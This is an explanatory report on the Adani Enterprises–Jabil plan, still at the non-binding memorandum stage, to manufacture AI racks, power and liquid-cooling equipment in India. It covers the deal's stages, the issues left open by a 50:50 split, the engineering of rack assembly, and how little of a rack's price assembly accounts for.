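# The Adani–Jabil plan to manufacture AI data centre equipment in India

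## The two companies and the equipment inside an AI data centre

Adani Enterprises, the flagship company of the Indian conglomerate Adani Group, and Jabil, a US manufacturer, plan to make AI data centre equipment in India through a joint venture that each would half own. They signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on 13 October 2026, and the venture still needs binding contracts and approvals, according to Evertiq's *Jabil and Adani plan 50:50 joint venture for AI hardware in India* (2026).

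A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data centre, most of those computers train or run AI models. This uses a lot of electrical power in a small space, so it requires special cabinets, heavier wiring and, increasingly, liquid cooling. According to VCCircle's *Apple supplier Jabil, Adani sign pact for AI data centre equipment venture* (2026), a Reuters report, the venture would make AI racks, servers, storage and networking equipment, power distribution units, liquid-cooling systems and transformers.

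### Adani Enterprises

Adani Enterprises began as a commodity trader, according to the Indian rating agency ICRA, and its main business now is starting other businesses. It invests in a new line of infrastructure, runs it until it can support itself, and then splits it off as a separately listed company. Adani Enterprises counts six listed companies that began this way. Together they run ports, transmit electricity, generate it from coal, sun and wind, distribute gas in cities, and sell food.

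Adani Enterprises still holds businesses in roads, mining and copper, eight airport concessions (including Mumbai's), and a green energy arm that makes solar modules and wind turbines. It also owns half of AdaniConneX, the group's data centre company. According to its *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26*, total income was ₹1.03 trillion in the financial year 2025–26, or about $11 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. The younger businesses that it is still building up brought in 68% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

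That record is decent evidence that Adani Enterprises can finance and finish large projects, but weaker evidence that it can make computer hardware, because none of the six spun-off companies makes electronics. A port or a power line can earn money for decades from one design, while AI hardware changes much faster. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, launched its Blackwell generation in 2024, followed by an improved version called Blackwell Ultra, and has since brought out a successor, Vera Rubin. A factory that builds such systems has to retool for each generation. Jabil has experience doing this, which partly explains why Adani wants a partner.

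Adani Enterprises is one of several companies in Adani Group. *Adani Enterprises and Jabil Target a Strategic Alliance*, the first announcement by Adani Group and Jabil in June, proposed combining Jabil's engineering with the group's green energy, logistics network and data centres. Much of this belongs to companies other than Adani Enterprises. Adani Ports runs the ports and logistics, and Adani Green Energy runs the renewable power business. Both are separately listed on the stock market. The Adani family owns 68% of Adani Ports and 62% of Adani Green Energy, according to the ownership chart that Adani Enterprises publishes. Adani Enterprises is Jabil's only partner in the October memorandum. If the venture wanted cheap power or port services from the sister companies, those companies would have their own outside shareholders to satisfy.

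### Jabil

Jabil is a contract manufacturer, a company that builds electronics designed or sold by other companies. It is based in St. Petersburg, Florida, and has more than sixty years of experience and over 100 sites around the world. Its best-known customer is Apple, for which it makes components. Its revenue of $36 billion in its 2026 financial year is roughly three times that of Adani Enterprises.

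Jabil is a contract manufacturer that offers electronic, mechanical and optical design, builds prototypes, buys parts, assembles and tests the finished systems, and ships them to order, according to edgar.tools' *JABIL INC*, a summary of the company's filings. It has units that each serve particular customers. Data centre equipment falls within Intelligent Infrastructure, one of its three divisions. Jabil has recently expanded beyond the computers themselves by buying Hanley Energy Group, which supplies power and energy management systems, and Mikros Technologies, which specialises in liquid cooling.

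Jabil already has a plant in Pune, in the state of Maharashtra. In September 2024 it signed a memorandum with the government of Tamil Nadu over a planned expansion in the city of Tiruchirappalli. Two months later it signed another, also non-binding, with the government of Gujarat, the state where Adani has its headquarters. The memorandum with Adani Enterprises is at least the third that Jabil has signed in India in a little over two years. The company clearly wants to grow there, but it has also shown that it will sign memoranda while it is still exploring its options, so the signature alone is modest evidence that a factory will follow.

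### Who supplies an AI data centre

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the AI rack, a cabinet of processors and networking, power and cooling parts that workers assemble and test as one system. NVIDIA's Blackwell design, for instance, joins 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic) and 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled system. No single company makes all of these parts, and the building that houses the racks needs other suppliers too.

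Production starts with chip designers such as NVIDIA, which pays other firms, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to fabricate its processors. NVIDIA describes its method as "extreme co-design", in which its engineers work on chips, racks, networking and cooling together. A manufacturer that builds an NVIDIA rack therefore mostly follows someone else's designs.

The chip designer also takes a very large share of the money. NVIDIA (2026) reported data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, about two and a half times Jabil's annual revenue from all its businesses. The comparison is rough, since NVIDIA supplies the whole industry and Jabil is one manufacturer among many, but it suggests that much of the value in a rack lies in its processors. Gautam Adani, the group's chairman, said in June that the alliance was a step towards "India's complete AI infrastructure stack". Processors,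 the most expensive layer of that stack, are not on the list of things the venture would make, so it would depend on outside suppliers for them.

Contract manufacturers and similar firms turn the chips into working machines. Some build to a customer's design, others (original design manufacturers) also draw up the design, and system integrators put together hardware from several makers. Many of the biggest are Taiwanese. NVIDIA estimates in its annual filing, *Segment Information*, that 76% of the data centre revenue it received from customers headquartered in Taiwan in its 2026 financial year was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. In these cases, a Taiwanese firm buys the chips, builds the machines, and sells them to an American or European company. Adani and Jabil hope to bring this business to India, and the firms that do it now are large and experienced.

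Companies such as Schneider Electric and Vertiv supply the electrical and cooling equipment around the racks. Their transformers and switchgear bring electricity into the building at a usable voltage and distribute it safely, and their cooling units remove the heat.

Hyperscalers are companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that run cloud computing on a very large scale. They build many data centres for themselves and rent space in others. Colocation is the business of renting out data centre space, with power and cooling, to tenants who usually bring their own computers.

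Suppose a hyperscaler wants one Blackwell rack for a data centre in India. It orders the rack from a contract manufacturer at an agreed price. The manufacturer buys the processors from NVIDIA and the memory, circuit boards, cables and metalwork from many other suppliers. Alternatively, the hyperscaler buys the processors itself, passes them to the manufacturer, and pays it only for the other parts and the labour. Workers fit everything into the cabinet, connect the coolant pipes, run the system hard to expose faults, and ship it. By then, the owner of the data centre has paid a construction firm for the building and equipment makers for the transformers, switchgear and cooling units. If the hyperscaler is a tenant there, it pays the owner rent and usually the electricity bill too. Technicians connect the rack to power, coolant and the network and test it again in place, a step called commissioning.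 The hyperscaler can then sell computing time on the rack to customers such as a bank or an AI start-up, whose fees have to cover all the earlier payments.

The venture would earn money at two points in this sequence, from selling the rack and from selling the power and cooling plant. In June Adani Enterprises (2026) told the Indian stock exchanges that the buyers would be global hyperscalers, colocation facilities and "enterprise data centers", which ordinary companies run for their own use. It named no customers, but promised a "single-source solution" in which one supplier provides both the racks and the surrounding equipment.

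The value of that promise depends on the buyer. A hyperscaler that owns its building pays for both the racks and the plant, so ordering them together could save it some trouble. In a colocation building, the owner usually chooses the transformers and the tenant chooses the racks. The same would apply to Adani's own data centres wherever tenants bring their own computers. AdaniConneX could choose to buy the venture's cooling units, but its tenants would decide whether to buy the venture's racks.

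### Factories and data centres

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, which is the rate at which they can use energy. For AI, the usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, which is what half a million two-kilowatt kettles would draw at once. Forecasts put the total capacity of India's data centres at 5 to 8 GW by 2030.

Adani and Jabil also measure factory capacity in gigawatts. "Multi-gigawatt" rack capacity means that the venture would make enough racks to draw several gigawatts when all are running. The racks could be installed in other owners' buildings, in India or elsewhere. The plan does not commit the venture to building any data centres.

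The plan is to manufacture equipment for data centres, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily think it was a construction project. The headline of IANS's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil plan to build mega AI, data centre infra platform* (2026) gives that impression, though the article describes manufacturing and assembly. w.media's *Adani Enterprises and Jabil form strategic partnership to develop AI infrastructure* (2026) also presented the partnership as already formed, when in June the companies had announced only that they intended to form an alliance. The companies are partly to blame, because their own June headline said they would build an "AI Data Center Infrastructure Platform". In the text of that announcement, "platform" means a manufacturing business and "infrastructure" means the equipment it would make. Constantin's *Adani and Jabil plan to make AI data-centre gear in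 India* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, was clearer. It described the products as "the physical guts of an AI data centre" and noted that the two sides had not yet signed an agreement.

The Jabil venture can also be confused with a separate Adani plan to build data centres. In February 2026, Adani Group pledged $100 billion for 5 GW of data centres running on renewable power by 2035, in Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). The June and October announcements about Jabil both mention this pledge as background, so articles about the factories often repeat the two figures, but neither describes the venture. Constantin noted in June that the companies "put no number on" its cost.

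The two plans overlap only in the installation and commissioning of equipment. Evertiq reported that the venture would also do this work, so its technicians would fit and start up its factories' products inside data centres. The owner would keep the building and run it afterwards.

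## What the companies have agreed so far

Adani Enterprises and Jabil want to form a joint venture, and have agreed that each would own half of it and roughly what it would make. Neither is legally bound to create it yet. Deals like this usually move from a statement of intent to a memorandum of understanding (MoU), then to a definitive agreement and an operating joint venture. The Adani–Jabil plan is at the MoU stage.

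### The stages of a joint venture deal

A statement of intent is a public announcement that companies want to do something together. It doesn't oblige them to do anything, and companies often make one while still working out what they want.

An MoU records the main points that the parties intend to agree. If it is non-binding, either side can drop the deal without owing the other compensation. Many non-binding MoUs still contain a few binding clauses, such as a promise to keep information confidential or to avoid talks with rivals for some months. Adani and Jabil have not said whether theirs has any.

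A definitive agreement is the binding contract that sets each partner's ownership, funding, control and duties. For a joint venture, this is usually a shareholders' agreement, with separate contracts for matters such as land, supplies and the use of designs. A partner that breaks it can be sued. The venture may not start as soon as the agreement is signed, because the deal often depends on regulators' approval. In that case, the partners pay in their money and receive their shares only after approval.

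After signing a contract, joint venture partners can take a long time to form a company, hire staff, set up a factory and find customers. Mike Dastoor, Jabil's chief executive, told analysts in June that building on spare land next to the company's North Carolina site would take another 12 to 18 months, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Jabil Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

### June 2026: a statement of intent

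On 15 June Adani Enterprises sent India's two main stock exchanges a media release in which Adani Group and Jabil announced "the intent to form a strategic alliance". The companies added that they were still working on the "definitive operational frameworks and formal documentation".

In the cover letter to its June 2026 filing, Adani Enterprises asked the exchanges only to keep the release on their records. A year earlier, when Adani Enterprises (2025) reported a copper-tube partnership with MetTube, it gave the nature of the agreement and the date of signing, named the two companies involved, and explained that each partner would take a half share in the other's company. This time Adani Enterprises had no such agreement with Jabil to describe.

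At the end of the June release, the companies listed risks to the plan, including that they might fail to "satisfactorily negotiate and execute a binding agreement". This confirms that no binding agreement existed at the time. It isn't evidence that the talks were going badly, because American companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

The release's wording helps explain why some headlines treated the alliance as already formed. After announcing their intent to form it, the companies wrote in the present tense that the alliance "integrates" their strengths, and Gautam Adani spoke of "our alliance with Jabil".

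Two days after the announcement, Dastoor raised the plan himself on Jabil's quarterly call with analysts and said three times that there was no definitive framework. When an analyst asked whether the companies would set up a joint venture or whether Adani would provide the money, he replied that "we haven't figured out structure and capital and all that", according to LSEG. He expected the plan to contribute meaningfully to Jabil's results in fiscal 2028 at the earliest.

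That answer is better evidence of how far the plan had progressed than anything in the release. Dastoor was enthusiastic about the plan and had good reason to make it sound advanced, yet he would not describe its structure. In mid-June the companies had a list of products and a shared ambition, but had not decided whether to own a company together.

### October 2026: a non-binding memorandum

On 13 October, Adani and Jabil announced that they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding for an equally owned joint venture. The venture would make, install and commission AI data centre equipment, Evertiq reported from Jabil's press release.

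IANS reported that the plan depends on the companies signing definitive agreements, obtaining "applicable approvals" and satisfying "customary conditions". The companies did not name the approvals. India lets foreign companies own factories in most industries without prior government approval, so the companies are more likely to need clearance from the competition authority and local permits for land, construction and electricity. Customary conditions in such contracts usually include approval by each partner's board and no serious damage to the business before the deal closes.

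The October memorandum sets out a structure for the plan announced in June, and in that sense it "formalizes" the announcement, as a Reuters report carried by VCCircle said. But it does not oblige either company to go ahead with the plan.

Jabil's history in India gives some reason to take its non-binding memorandum with Adani seriously. Four months after signing an exploratory memorandum with Gujarat, Jabil announced that it would open a factory in the state, its second in India, under that memorandum. But Jabil could decide on that factory largely by itself, whereas here it has to agree on money and control with Adani, which has its own interests.

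By early December 2026, there was no news of a definitive agreement, an approval or a site for the joint venture. In November, Adani Enterprises set out plans to invest ₹350 billion to ₹400 billion (about $4 billion) a year over the next two years. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Adani Group* (2026) listed the main areas as airports, data centres and a plastics complex at the port of Mundra, but not the Jabil venture. This omission is only weak evidence about Adani's commitment, because a company is unlikely to budget prominently for a venture it has not yet contracted to build.

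A binding deal would probably become public quickly. US rules require a listed company to report a binding agreement within four business days if it is material and outside the company's ordinary business. Jabil might decide the venture is too small to count as material, but both companies have publicised it at every step so far.

### What changed between June and October

The product list is much the same in both announcements. The largest changes concern who would own the business and how.

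| | June release | October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Indian partner | Adani Enterprises in the headline, Adani Group in the text | Adani Enterprises |
| Legal form | "Strategic alliance" | Joint venture, half each |
| Computing equipment | AI racks, servers, storage, networking | AI racks, servers, storage, networking |
| Power and cooling equipment | Power distribution units, coolant distribution units, transformers, switchgear, bus bars, thermal management systems | Power distribution units, liquid-cooling systems, transformers |
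| Services | "Design-to-deployment" supply | Installation and commissioning |
| Rack capacity | Multi-gigawatt | Multi-gigawatt |
| Markets | Data centres worldwide, with India as an export hub | Indian demand, with support for exports |

The October announcement answered the analyst's question about structure. It also settled that the partner would be Adani Enterprises and not the wider group.

Installation and commissioning make June's "design-to-deployment" promise more specific, and they affect the venture's duties as well as its sales. A company that installs racks, rather than just handing them over at the factory gate, has to send technicians to the customer's building and may have to pay if the equipment starts up late.

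The companies toned down their language about exports. In June they wanted to turn India into a "dominant global manufacturer and exporter of AI hardware". In October they proposed a manufacturing base that would serve domestic demand and support exports. Gautam Adani changed his wording too, from "our alliance" to "our proposed joint venture". These changes are small, but they all make the language more cautious, as one would expect once lawyers have started drafting.

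Switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control the building's power) and bus bars (the metal bars that carry heavy currents) appeared in the June list but not in the main reports of the October announcement. The companies probably haven't dropped them. News reports shorten press releases, and Evertiq and Reuters both introduced their equipment lists with "including", so the lists may be only examples. Jabil already builds switchgear in Memphis, Tennessee, as Dastoor mentioned in June. If the venture did leave switchgear out, customers would have to buy it elsewhere, and the venture would not be the "single-source solution" promised in June.

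Coverage of the October announcement also doesn't mention the June forecast of "thousands of highly skilled engineering jobs". The companies had never given a date or a more exact number for those jobs.

### What equal ownership leaves to negotiate

The 50:50 split settles only how the partners would divide the shares. The definitive agreement has to cover much more, and equal ownership makes several of the remaining points harder to agree on, because neither partner can outvote the other.

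**Board control.** Partners with equal shares normally appoint equal numbers of directors, but they must also decide who picks the chair and the chief executive. If the venture is an Indian company, the model rules in India's Companies Act would give the chair of the board a casting vote when the directors are tied. A partner that always chose the chair would then control the board with only half of the shares. Companies can write different rules, and equal partners often remove the casting vote or take turns appointing the chair.

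The partners also usually agree on a list of decisions that need the consent of both. Contracts with the partners' own businesses would be an important item on that list. Suppose the venture sells cooling units to AdaniConneX, the data centre company that Adani Enterprises half owns, for $10 million less than another customer would pay. Ignoring tax, Adani Enterprises loses $5 million through its half of the venture and gains $5 million through its half of AdaniConneX. Jabil loses $5 million and gains nothing. Jabil would therefore want a say over any such sale, and Adani would want the same over parts the venture bought from Jabil.

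The partners will eventually disagree about something important. One might want to retool the factory for NVIDIA's next generation of racks while the other prefers to wait for firm orders. With equal votes, they would be deadlocked, and the business changes so fast that a delay of a few months could lose them a customer.

Most agreements send such a dispute to the two chief executives first, and then perhaps to a mediator. Some end with a "shoot-out" clause, in which one partner names a price and the other must either sell its own half or buy the first partner's half at that price. This encourages a fair price, since the partner naming it does not know whether it will buy or sell. The clause works less well when only one partner could run the business alone. Adani has never made computer hardware, so it might have to sell to Jabil at a price it thought too low.

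A new factory often needs more money than its owners planned. Suppose Adani and Jabil have each put in $100 million and the venture needs another $100 million. Each should pay $50 million. If Jabil declines and Adani pays the full amount for new shares at the original price, Adani will have put in $200 million of the $300 million total, so its stake will rise to two-thirds and Jabil's will fall to one-third.

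Ownership stays equal only as long as both partners keep paying into the venture. This matters for Jabil, which prefers to spend little on plant. The agreement could require both partners to pay up to a fixed limit, let one lend money to the venture instead of buying shares, or have the venture borrow from banks. The companies have not said which they favour.

**Exclusivity.** Adani may want Jabil to promise not to compete with the venture in India. Jabil already makes networking equipment there, which is also on the venture's list of products. Dastoor told analysts that Jabil's Indian revenue had almost doubled over the past year, partly because of demand for networking gear. The partners will have to decide whether Jabil moves this work into the venture and gives up half of the profit, or keeps it and competes with a company it half owns.

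Jabil could ask for something in return, such as a commitment by Adani's data centres to buy from the venture. Adani Enterprises could not make that commitment alone, because it owns only half of AdaniConneX and the other owner would have to agree.

**Exit.** Partners usually restrict each other's right to sell, often by giving the remaining partner the first chance to buy. Adani Enterprises has an unusual interest in these terms because it might later list the venture separately, as it has done with earlier businesses. Jabil would then share ownership with stock market investors instead of the conglomerate it chose for its land, power and connections. Jabil could ask for the right to block a listing, or to sell its shares if one went ahead.

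The factories would use designs from several owners. NVIDIA and the hyperscalers own many of the rack and server designs, and the venture would need their permission to use them. Jabil has power designs from Hanley Energy Group and liquid-cooling designs from Mikros Technologies. Jabil could license these to the venture and take them back if the partnership ended, or transfer them outright, which would make the venture more valuable but weaken Jabil's position.

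The partners also need a rule for improvements to designs. If the venture's engineers in India improve a Mikros cooling plate, Jabil will want to use the better version in its American factories, and Adani will want to be paid for its half of the work. Dastoor said in June that Jabil likes to avoid the risks of owning products and intellectual property. This suggests Jabil would rather manufacture other companies' designs than have the venture develop its own, but he was describing Jabil's general model, not the terms with Adani.

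Equal joint ventures routinely deal with these problems. Adani Enterprises has experience with such ventures, since it already shares ownership of AdaniConneX and agreed to the 50-50 swap with MetTube. But resolving the problems takes time, and any one of them could end the talks.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The companies have not yet published most of the facts that one would need to judge the venture as an investment:

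- **Investment.** They have given no total cost, no contribution from either partner and no split between shares and debt.
- **Site.** The factories would be in India, but the companies have named no state or city and have not said how many factories there would be.
- **Start date.** Dastoor's remark about fiscal 2028 concerned Jabil's results. The companies have set no date for construction or first production, nor a public deadline for the definitive agreement.
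- **Customers.** They have described the kinds of buyer they want, such as hyperscalers, but have announced no orders.
- **Annual output.** "Multi-gigawatt" is the only measure of capacity, with no exact figure and no year by which the factories would reach it. The companies have given no output at all for transformers or cooling equipment.

Some of these gaps are normal at this stage. Companies rarely name a site before they have secured the land, because the seller could raise the price. The lack of a customer matters more, since Dastoor told analysts in June that Jabil expands capacity in line with "visible customer demand". If Jabil holds the venture to that standard, it will want at least one large buyer before it commits much money.

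## What the factories would make

Adani and Jabil have given more detail about the products than about any other part of the plan. Most of the work on the AI racks would be assembly and testing, because other companies make the chips that account for most of the racks' price.

Adani and Jabil have not said which models they would build, but NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a good example of a current liquid-cooled rack. It holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) in a cabinet 2.3 metres tall, 1.2 metres deep and 60 centimetres wide, according to GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* gives its weight as about 1.8 tonnes. NVIDIA puts its maximum power at 227 kilowatts (kW) for planning purposes, about as much as 113 electric kettles use.

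### Building and testing a rack

Production starts with surface-mount assembly, which turns a bare circuit board into a working one. A machine prints solder paste onto the board's metal contacts, robots set chips and other components on the paste, and an oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Cameras then check the visible joints, and X-ray machines check those beneath large chips. According to the parts list in Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026), a Vera Rubin rack contains about 200 boards. Of these, 36 are main computing boards, which each carry two GPUs and a CPU.

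This step depends heavily on skilled engineers, who have to adjust the oven's temperature and timing for each design because large boards with many layers heat unevenly and can warp. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that an assembler earns $450 for building and testing one computing board, whose two GPUs together cost $110,000. If a factory ruined one board in 250 and had to pay for the GPUs, it would lose almost everything it earned from this step.

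Workers then fit the boards into trays. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays is a complete server with four GPUs, two CPUs, storage drives and network ports. DataCenterNews reported that NVIDIA has removed the cables, hoses and fans from inside the tray, which the company says has cut assembly time from hours to one minute. That minute covers only joining finished modules, not building and testing them.

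"Box build", a term from the June announcement, means putting finished parts into their enclosure, here the cabinet. Workers install the power shelves, which convert the building's electricity into the form the rack uses, and a metal bar that carries it to the trays. They then slide in the compute trays and nine switch trays, which pass data between the GPUs. Philpot reported that assembling the whole rack takes about two hours, down from about two days for the previous design.

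Much of the cabling comes ready-made in four cartridges, which are bundles of copper cable at the back of the rack. The trays plug into the cartridges as they slide into the rack. The cartridges link all 72 GPUs so that they can work on one problem together. A single bad connection can therefore slow the whole rack, and technicians may not find the fault until they run all the GPUs at once.

Workers also connect each tray to the manifolds, which are vertical pipes that supply cool liquid and take away warm liquid. Before adding liquid, technicians usually check for leaks by filling the pipes with pressurised gas and watching for a drop in pressure, because leaking gas does not harm the electronics. The factory has to do this work before the rack reaches the customer, because the rack has no fans and even a short test run needs coolant.

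Power supply and test equipment are most likely to limit output during load testing, when technicians run each rack at or near full power for hours or days so that weak parts fail in the factory. Suppose a factory ships ten Vera Rubin racks a day and tests each one for two days. It would have 20 racks running at any time, drawing about 4.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. With only 2 megawatts available for testing, the factory could ship about four racks a day, even if it hired more assembly workers.

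A rack factory therefore needs something like a small data centre inside it, with its own transformers and cooling plant. In June, Dastoor called building capacity the "main gating factor" for the venture, according to LSEG's transcript. He did not break this down, but for racks it must include the electrical connection and test bays as well as floor space.

After testing, workers usually drain the coolant, pack the rack to protect it from shocks and ship it upright. The rack puts about 2.5 tonnes on each square metre of floor, several times what a typical office floor can carry, so the customer has to prepare the building and the route to the computer room.

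The venture's technicians would then install and commission the rack. Testing it again in place can reveal connections that came loose on the journey and faults in the building's power and cooling systems. The technicians also have to check the building's cooling water. GIGABYTE requires it to meet published quality limits, because dirt and corrosion can clog the narrow passages in cooling equipment.

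### How power reaches the chips

Builders divide a data centre into white space, the rooms that hold the computers, and grey space, the areas that hold the power and cooling systems. The venture would make equipment for both.

A large data centre usually receives electricity at high voltage, because less is lost as heat in the cables. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high for as much of the route as they safely can, and lower it in stages.

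Transformers in the grey space lower the voltage from thousands of volts to a few hundred. Switchgear directs the electricity to different parts of the building and cuts off a faulty section before it damages the rest. Data centres use switchgear on both sides of the transformers, and Jabil's Memphis plant makes both the medium-voltage and low-voltage kinds. Copper or aluminium bus bars then carry the current towards the computers.

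In the white space, power distribution units divide the supply into smaller circuits for individual racks. They usually have a breaker for each circuit, so that a fault in one rack does not shut down its neighbours, and meters that record each rack's power use.

The Vera Rubin rack has four power shelves, each rated at 110 kW, which convert alternating current into direct current at 54 volts. Any three could supply 227 kW, so the rack can keep running if one fails. The rack's bus bar carries the current to the trays, where circuits lower the voltage to 12 volts and then to about 1 volt at the chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*.

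GIGABYTE rates that bus bar at 5,000 amperes. At full power it carries about 4,200 amperes (227,000 watts divided by 54 volts), so it could not supply a much more powerful rack. The industry's solution is to deliver direct current at 800 volts, which would cut the current for the same rack to about 284 amperes. Morgan Stanley expects NVIDIA to adopt this widely with its next platform, Rubin Ultra, in the second half of 2027.

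Jabil does not expect the venture to contribute meaningfully before fiscal 2028, which begins in September 2027, and by then customers may be asking for 800-volt equipment. The change could help a newcomer, since established suppliers also have to redesign their products. But if the partners equip a factory for today's designs, they might have to retool part of it soon after it opens.

### How heat leaves the building

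Almost all of the electricity a rack uses turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, metal blocks called cold plates sit against the hottest chips and absorb their heat. Coolant flows through channels inside each plate, warms up, and leaves through the manifold.

From there the coolant goes to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat passes through thin metal walls into a separate loop of water that runs through the building, and the coolant returns to the rack. Keeping the two loops apart protects the narrow channels over the chips from the building's dirtier water. The unit can sit inside a rack, in a row of racks, or in the grey space.

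The pumps have to move a lot of liquid. Heating one kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so if water absorbs 227 kW from a rack and warms by 10°C, about 5.4 litres must pass through the rack every second. A data centre with a hundred such racks needs about 540 litres per second, and the flow must be continuous because the chips would overheat quickly without it.

The building's water loop carries the heat outside. Vera Rubin accepts coolant at up to 45°C, so in mild weather dry coolers (large radiators with fans) can remove the heat without chillers, the refrigeration machines that otherwise use much of a cooling system's electricity. NVIDIA expects a cool place such as Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, but a site in Arizona to need it for much of the year. Inland Indian cities, where summer afternoons often pass 40°C, have a climate closer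 to Arizona's. A factory that serves both India and export markets would need to make cooling products for different climates.

In June the companies promised "full-spectrum" white space and grey space equipment. Their list included coolant distribution units and "advanced thermal management systems", which could cover dry coolers and chillers. It did not include backup generators or the batteries that keep computers running until the generators start. If the list was complete, customers would need another supplier for both.

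### What Mikros and Hanley add

Jabil bought Mikros Technologies and Hanley Energy Group, which gave it both engineers who can design parts of the power and cooling systems and factories that can build them.

Mikros designs cold plates with very fine coolant channels, called microchannels. Many small channels put more metal in contact with the coolant than a few large ones, and heat has less distance to travel through the liquid. The cold plate can therefore remove more heat from the same area of chip, or keep the chip cool with warmer water. However, the pumps have to supply more pressure, and dirt can clog the channels more easily. This trade-off becomes more attractive as chips use more power in much the same space.

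But Jabil may have few opportunities to use Mikros's designs in NVIDIA servers. 3DTested's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* described an unconfirmed plan for NVIDIA to supply Vera Rubin compute trays with the cooling parts already inside. If the venture receives trays that way, Mikros's cold plates would be more useful in racks that hyperscalers design around their own chips.

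Hanley works on the electrical supply between the grid connection and the racks. Its energy management systems monitor and control that supply, and its expertise helps Jabil design it as a whole. An engineer who knows how a rack behaves can choose the right breakers, bus bars and distribution units for it, and ensure that a fault trips the nearest breaker rather than the one that feeds the whole room.

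Power management is particularly useful for AI because the load changes quickly. GPUs training a model often start and pause together, so a whole room's power draw can swing within moments. NVIDIA gave the Vera Rubin rack 20 times more energy storage to keep its power steady.

Data centres also leave some power unused, because they reserve enough for every rack to run at its peak. NVIDIA's software shifts spare power between racks, and the company says a site designed around its power-saving methods can hold up to 40% more GPUs. The software needs an accurate model of how electricity flows through the building, and meters like those Hanley supplies can help check that model. NVIDIA controls the software, so Hanley would supply the equipment around it.

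Mikros and Hanley also strengthen Jabil's position in the partnership. Adani knows how to build power lines and substations, but neither partner could easily design a cold plate or a data centre power system without the kind of expertise Mikros and Hanley have. That expertise gives the venture little extra control over the racks, since the most important designs and components still come from chip companies.

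### What the venture would have to buy

The factories' most important purchase would be AI processors, which they would not make themselves because making chips requires far more expensive plants and different skills. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA designs the AI processors, the CPUs and the main networking chips.

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips on top of one another. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks right beside the GPU's processor so that data can move between them very quickly. Each Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes of this memory. GPUs arrive at a rack factory with the memory already built in, so the venture could not add its own or switch to a cheaper supplier. A memory shortage would still hurt the venture by reducing the number of GPUs available.

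The rack also uses ordinary memory for its CPUs, which comes on separate modules. Morgan Stanley thinks either NVIDIA or the hyperscaler could buy these modules. The assembler would have little control over their price in either case.

Surface-mount technology attaches components to circuit boards that another factory has made. Adani and Jabil's product lists do not include these bare boards. Specialist companies make them by pressing together many layers of copper wiring and insulation, then drilling and plating tiny holes to connect the layers. The main computing board in Vera Rubin has 26 layers, and a connecting board in each compute tray has 44. Morgan Stanley names the Taiwanese companies Unimicron and ZDT among the suppliers that stand to benefit.

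Dastoor told analysts in June that lead times for high-bandwidth memory and dense circuit boards were getting longer, and that hyperscalers and other large customers get "more than their fair share" of some scarce parts. The venture's choice of customer could therefore affect its output. A factory filling a hyperscaler's order might receive parts while one of the same size, building for smaller customers, sat idle.

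The venture would also buy many smaller parts, such as connectors and valves. Shein (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* that the parts of a Vera Rubin system come from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. One missing part can delay an otherwise complete rack.

### How much of the price comes from assembly

Morgan Stanley estimated in May 2026 that a hyperscaler would pay about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. The table groups the bank's figures and adds the most likely source of each part, judging from the venture's product list.

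| Part of the rack | Estimated price | Share of total | Likely source for the venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $3,960,000 | 50.7% | Bought |
| Memory and storage | $2,001,600 | 25.7% | Bought |
| Switch and networking chips | $720,000 | 9.2% | Bought |
| CPUs | $180,000 | 2.3% | Bought |
| Bare circuit boards | $116,730 | 1.5% | Bought |
| Power supplies | $76,000 | 1.0% | Bought or made |
| Cooling parts | $72,080 | 0.9% | Bought or made |
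| Chip substrates and capacitors | $24,660 | 0.3% | Bought |
| Other parts | $623,278 | 8.0% | Mostly bought |
| Final rack assembly and testing | $28,800 | 0.4% | Done by the venture |
| **Total** | **$7,803,148** | **100%** | |

The last row understates what an assembler adds because it leaves out earlier work on the boards and trays, which Morgan Stanley counts separately. That work includes $16,200 for assembling and testing the computing boards and $32,400 for the compute trays. All of the assembler's work on one rack comes to $149,646, or about 1.9% of the price.

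This is an outside estimate, and some details are uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* counted the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory on top of the $2 million memory figure, while Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* included it in that figure. The prices are also those the customer pays, so they include each supplier's profit.

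None of this changes the main result much. If the true price of the rack were 20% higher or lower, the same assembly work would account for between 1.6% and 2.4% of it. Morgan Stanley warns that assemblers may also supply things its figures leave out, but they would have to supply much more to reach even 5% of the price, or about $390,000 a rack.

Assembly is also becoming a smaller part of the price, although assemblers earn more from each rack. Morgan Stanley estimated that assembly made up $108,213, or 2.7%, of the price of a previous-generation rack. The new rack has more boards to build and test, but the cost of its GPUs and memory has risen much faster than the cost of assembly.

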